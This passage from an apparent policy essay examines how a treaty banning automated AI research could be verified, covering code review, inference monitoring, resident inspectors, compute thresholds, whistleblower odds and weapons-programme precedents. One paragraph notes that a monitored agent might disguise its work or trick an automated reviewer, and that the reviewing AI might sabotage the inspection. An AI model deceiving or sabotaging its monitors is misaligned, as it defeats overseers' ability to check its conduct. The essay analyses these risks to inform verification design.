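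The version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would have an international agency conduct the interviews and audits instead, and would monitor researchers' whereabouts as well as their employment. A lab might find an international auditor less threatening than one employed by a rival government. But Baker and colleagues point out that an international body could take longer to set up and would lack the major powers' intelligence capabilities.

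Scher lists 28 ways to verify or support research restrictions, and considers automated review the most promising for declared organisations. In code review, an AI system would check a lab's code, experiment logs and research documents, and report only possible violations to inspectors. It could flag a new training algorithm whether a person or an AI agent had written it. Inference monitoring would similarly check the instructions models receive, the tools they use and the text they produce. Many AI companies already monitor their models for other banned uses. Scher thinks adding AI research to the banned uses would be fairly easy, but proving to outsiders that the monitoring covered everything would be much harder.

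The MIRI draft already includes a search for unfamiliar algorithms, in the form of training review. A training run above 10²² FLOP could begin only after American and Chinese inspectors at the site had both approved it in writing, and it could use only techniques from an approved list. A secret laboratory that wanted to use a better algorithm on a large monitored cluster would therefore have to show the inspectors the code.

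These methods would detect different parts of the weekend project from the previous section. Code review could find the agent's new training code on Saturday, while training review would find it only when the lab tried to use it in a large run. Inference monitoring could detect the agent's proposal for the next experiment. Compute accounting could help show whether the log of two hundred experiments was complete, although a few small unlogged experiments would fall within the measurement error.

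An automated reviewer could miss violations or raise false alarms. An agent might disguise its work or trick the reviewer into approving it, and Scher also considers whether the reviewing AI might sabotage the inspection. If a system checked a million agent sessions a week and wrongly flagged one in a thousand, inspectors would have a thousand innocent sessions to read each week. The reviewer would also need a clear rule to apply, such as a limit on how many experiments an agent may run between approvals. Scher suggests a cryptographically signed record of an organisation's code for later audits. A similar record of each experiment and its approval would make it harder for a lab to rewrite its logs later.

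Human auditors could start work before many of the technical systems are ready. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978, and Scher and colleagues report that each plant has two. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes similar inspectors for AI companies, who could question staff, examine equipment and use AI agents to search company data. It argues that inspectors could make an unapproved training run extremely difficult to hide. This is plausible for a run that occupies thousands of chips for weeks, but less so for an experiment that uses one pod for an afternoon.

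AI companies began to host something like resident inspectors in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that six METR employees had access similar to that of its own staff, and compared them to resident bank examiners. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

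These arrangements show that outsiders can work inside a frontier lab, but the evaluators are there by agreement with the companies. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, works for a public regulator, and the plant's owner cannot operate without one. Redactions are also a bigger problem for a treaty than for a public report, because a rival government would want to see the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's earlier study before accepting that a lab had complied.

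The lab's own government would have reason to refuse inspectors access to the code and weights, since these could help a competitor or a foreign military. Baker and colleagues propose a secure computing facility in which the inspectors provide and operate the computers, while the inspected side controls the building and checks everything that leaves it. The inspectors could run their tests on the lab's files and take out only a pass or fail result. Scher and Thiergart call computing infrastructure that both sides trust "a tall order". AI auditors might help, because the facility could erase their memory after each inspection. But if the lab failed and disputed the result, other governments would have little evidence to act on. The parties would have to agree in advance how much more the inspectors could reveal.

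## Estimates of whether secret automated research could be found

Auditors and code reviewers can only inspect sites they know about. A government or company determined to break a ban would probably do the research somewhere else, and many people doubt that anyone would notice.

### The sceptics' case

The argument against detection has four premises:

- Useful AI experiments fit on clusters of chips too small to find.
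- AI systems can replace the staff who might otherwise reveal a secret project.
- Running those AI researchers takes few chips.
- Better algorithms keep reducing the compute that a violator needs.

If all four are true, a violator could make dangerous progress with one modest building and a few people. Few writers defend the whole argument, but several defend parts of it. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, criticised a proposal for the United States and China to deter each other from building superintelligence by threatening sabotage. The threat only works if each country can see how far the other has got. According to the commentary, counting chips and data centres "probably does not by itself accurately forecast overall progress", and a breakthrough might come too quickly for intelligence agencies to react.

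Its main example is DeepSeek-R1, which surprised American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek had been publishing its models and methods for months, so the officials misjudged a public project. This is weaker evidence than it seems that they would miss a hidden one.

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, who then led the AI company Cohere's research lab, argued that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain, and changing too fast, for a fixed FLOP limit to work. She was criticizing the American and European rules of the time, but a treaty limit would have the same problem. In *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* (2026), Goldstein supports AI arms control but sees "extraordinary barriers" to it, including China's probable refusal.

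Scher, a researcher who works on how to verify a ban, calls a cluster of eight H100s "small enough to be effectively undetectable" and knows of no method that could reliably find all such clusters in the world.

### What fits on a small cluster

Scher's figure comes from Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025). Barnett, also at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that the developers of Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 used in pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. He used the original papers to estimate how much computation the experiments behind each innovation took and how powerful the hardware was. About half of the innovations would have been possible with no more than eight H100s. The previous section's estimate of 10²¹ FLOP, roughly the compute used to train GPT-2 in 2019, comes from the same study. It applies to total computation,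 while the eight-H100 figure applies to hardware, and some innovations fall under only one of the two limits. For example, ZeRO, a method for training across many chips, took almost no computation but needed hardware equivalent to about 50 H100s.

At the effective speed assumed in the previous section, eight H100s reach 10²¹ FLOP in under four days:

10²¹ ÷ (8 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 312,500 seconds ≈ 3.6 days

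Eight H100s fit in a single server and cost about $250,000. Under the MIRI draft, anyone could own twice that many without monitoring, so the violator might only have to hide what the chips were being used for.

Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments and later tests at larger scale, so the researchers probably used more compute than he counted, though researchers short of chips could use less. The compute required is also rising, and if the trends continued to 2028, a typical innovation would take about 1,000 H100s and 10²⁴ FLOP. Those chips would cost around $30 million and draw perhaps 1.4 megawatts with cooling. A government could easily afford them, and they would be easier to hide than a frontier data centre. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

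An idea that works in a small experiment may fail in a large model, or help much more than expected. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without various innovations and compared how much compute each needed to reach the same performance. At small scale, the tested innovations together cut the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. An earlier study had estimated a 22,000-fold efficiency gain between 2012 and 2023.

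Gundlach and colleagues attribute most of the difference to innovations that help more as training runs grow. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an older design, the LSTM, to reach one level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that the transformer and a better rule for balancing model size against training data accounted for 88% of the gains they could reconstruct, measured on a logarithmic scale. A laboratory with only a few chips could not fully exploit such gains and might never discover them.

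But the history of these two innovations partly supports the sceptics. The transformer is also in Barnett's list, and its inventors' published experiments took only about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 could repeat in 28 hours. The balancing rule is a better example for the other side. Researchers got it wrong in 2020, partly because their models were too small, and others corrected it in 2022 with larger ones. A hidden laboratory could therefore find some important ideas and be badly misled about others. The 88% is also a long extrapolation, since the largest model that Gundlach and colleagues trained for their scaling tests had 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), against 671 billion in DeepSeek-V3.

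### Can AI researchers make up for missing chips?

A hidden laboratory might have plenty of AI researchers but few chips for their experiments, so its progress would depend on how far careful thinking can replace experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated this as an elasticity of substitution, based on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek had changed their mix of staff and compute as prices changed. If the elasticity is above 1, more of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, but if it is below 1, the shortage eventually limits progress.

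When Whitfill and Wu treated all research compute alike, they estimated an elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute of 2.58, which means researchers can replace compute quite easily. When they instead counted how many experiments a lab could run near the size of its largest models, their estimate was about zero, which means extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. They had only 27 observations and had to assume that every lab's research compute was always a third of its training compute.

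Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, argues that compute probably wouldn't hold back a leading lab until late in the process. Better algorithms make each experiment cheaper, and researchers can learn to extrapolate from smaller ones. Davidson also points out that the largest training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of chips. The world can therefore run fewer experiments near that size than it could ten years ago, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. He illustrates the disagreement with a standard economic formula:

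pace = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Here 1 stands for today's level of each quantity, and ρ describes how well labour replaces compute. If ρ is negative, the pace has a ceiling however many AI researchers are added. With today's compute, the ceiling is about 6 times today's pace at ρ = −0.4, a value estimated for American manufacturing. It is about 32 times at −0.2 and 1,000 times at −0.1. Davidson thinks the true value is most likely between −0.2 and 0.

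The ceiling in this formula is proportional to compute, so a hidden laboratory with a thousandth of a leading lab's research compute could never exceed 0.6% of that lab's present pace at ρ = −0.4, or 3% at −0.2. At −0.1 it could just about match the lab. The same secret site could therefore be almost harmless or a serious rival, depending on the value of ρ, which nobody has measured well. These ceilings would rise over time if experiments came to need less compute. Davidson also warns that economists have never tested the formula with such extreme ratios of labour to compute.

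More recent work has not settled the dispute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) calls the earlier estimates inconclusive, although Whitfill and Wu are among its co-authors. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) calls the evidence "mixed". Its co-authors include Davidson, Hinton, Bengio and OpenAI's Pachocki.

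Automated researchers need chips too. Chan and colleagues calculate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. A thousandth of that compute would still support thousands, about as many as the frontier companies employ now. This supports the sceptics' claim about inference, but only once AI reaches expert level. Chips running automated researchers can't run experiments at the same time. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI increased the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding agents 100-fold in the six months to July 2026. A hidden laboratory would also have to divide its chips between the two uses, and it would have far fewer of them.

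Algorithmic progress could reduce the compute a secret site needs, but estimates of its speed vary widely. Training a model that requires 10²⁶ FLOP today would take a site with 1,000 H100s almost eight years. If better algorithms cut the requirement threefold every year, a run started three years from now could produce an equally capable model in about 107 days. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates from 1.5-fold a year, for small pretraining runs, to tenfold, for the whole development process. At 1.5-fold, that later run would still take more than two years, and at tenfold it would take three days. Past progress also came from thousands of researchers with growing amounts of compute, and a ban would remove much of both.

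### People who might talk

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to be the most effective ways to find covert projects. An invented example shows why the number of staff matters so much. If each person has a 1% chance of reporting the project in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.99ⁿ, where n is the number of staff

A secret project with 200 staff has an estimated 87% chance of being exposed in its first year. With 10 staff, the chance is about 10% in the first year and about 40% over five years. Replacing researchers with AI therefore helps a violator avoid exposure as well as do the research. This option is still limited, because people take some part in all of Anthropic's research and development. A secret site also needs electricians, guards and someone to buy the chips. But Scher concedes that a violator needs only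 compute once AI can do the research.

Governments could try to raise the 1%. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. An AI agreement could offer similar rewards, as well as asylum for the whistleblower's family. Scher also suggests sting operations, in which agents pose as a secret project trying to hire researchers or rent chips.

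Intelligence agencies could track chip purchases and hiring, and watch the perhaps tens of thousands of people with relevant skills. A halt in publication can also be a sign of secret research. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and inferred that there was a secret bomb project. This sign would be less useful in AI, because leading companies already keep much of their research secret.

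### Secret weapons programmes

The Soviet biological weapons programme is the most discouraging precedent. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. Western governments suspected a violation after anthrax from a military site killed more than 60 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The West learned the programme's scale only after Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain in 1989.

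If 30,000 people worked in the programme for 15 years, that is one decisive defection in 450,000 person-years. At that rate, even a team of 200 would have less than a 1 in 2,000 chance of being exposed each year. The 1% in the example above might be far too high for a closed state. However, the Convention had no inspectors, so this precedent is weak evidence of how likely whistleblowers and inspectors together would be to expose a programme.

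Nuclear programmes have a more mixed record. An Iranian opposition group exposed the enrichment site at Natanz in 2002. In 2009 the American, British and French leaders revealed another, built inside a mountain at Fordow, before it had enriched any uranium. But in 2010 North Korea surprised a visiting American scientist, Siegfried Hecker, with a finished enrichment plant at Yongbyon, a complex that foreign agencies had watched for years. Nuclear inspectors can also swab for traces of uranium. AI inspectors would lack that advantage, because a computation leaves nothing comparable behind. They could look for AI chips, but ordinary businesses buy those too.

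Monitoring of Iraq produced both a missed programme and a false alarm. Before the 1991 Gulf War, international inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites but missed a secret enrichment programme. In 2002, American intelligence agencies judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion. A false alarm about AI could also be dangerous. In a hypothetical scenario published by AI Frontiers, China stockpiles chips for a national cloud service, and American officials mistake this for a race to superintelligence.

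An agreement could let governments check such suspicions by demanding an inspection. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand one at short notice anywhere in another member's territory, and the inspected state has no right to refuse. Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. It may deter violations, or governments may fear the embarrassment of a mistaken accusation. A further difficulty for AI is that a violator could drive an eight-chip server away in a van before the inspectors arrived.

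Large sites are much easier to assess. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia had about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI already knew where the site was, and finding a secret site is harder than assessing it. A large site's power use would help searchers, since 100,000 hidden H100s would need roughly 140 megawatts. A search could plausibly find a site that large but miss a hundred sites with eight chips each.

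### How supporters of a ban reply

MIRI's researchers accept much of this. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge, because they could house both the experiments and the AI researchers who design them. His proposals would make secret research slower and less useful even if nobody finds it.

Scher guesses that only 1–10% of the research effort would remain if the research were a crime, because most researchers and investors obey the law. The guess is least convincing for the most worrying violator, a government that runs its own secret project and has no fear of prosecution. Criminal law also works by deterring people, so it would matter less as AI took over the research.

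Violators would also have trouble using what they discovered. They would need many more chips to train a large model, and if they used a monitored cluster, a review of the training run could expose the new algorithm. This is a good argument for now, as the eight-year training run suggests, but it gets weaker as algorithms improve. Scher acknowledges that these obstacles cannot stop a violator who both develops and uses an algorithm at secret sites.

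A violator who wants to automate the research needs a capable model as well as hidden chips. Governments could therefore act early by stopping companies from developing such models, or at least from releasing their weights, and by requiring better security against theft. Scher doubts that company security could withstand a well-resourced state. Releases may be a more urgent problem than theft, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, and Chan and colleagues cite an estimate that open models are only four months behind the best closed ones. Scher and colleagues add that waiting to act would give chips time to spread and more companies time to learn how to make them.

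The IDAIS scientists propose starting work on verification before there is an agreement to verify. In their 2024 Venice statement, they asked for independent research into ways for states to check safety claims made by developers and potentially by other states. In Shanghai in 2025, they called for red lines that states could verify, and for states to build the technical capacity to verify them. Chan and colleagues similarly want governments to fund verification research and prepare the tools in advance. These measures would not find an eight-chip cluster, but some of the tools for monitoring larger sites could take five years to build, and governments that wait for a treaty would lack them in its first years.
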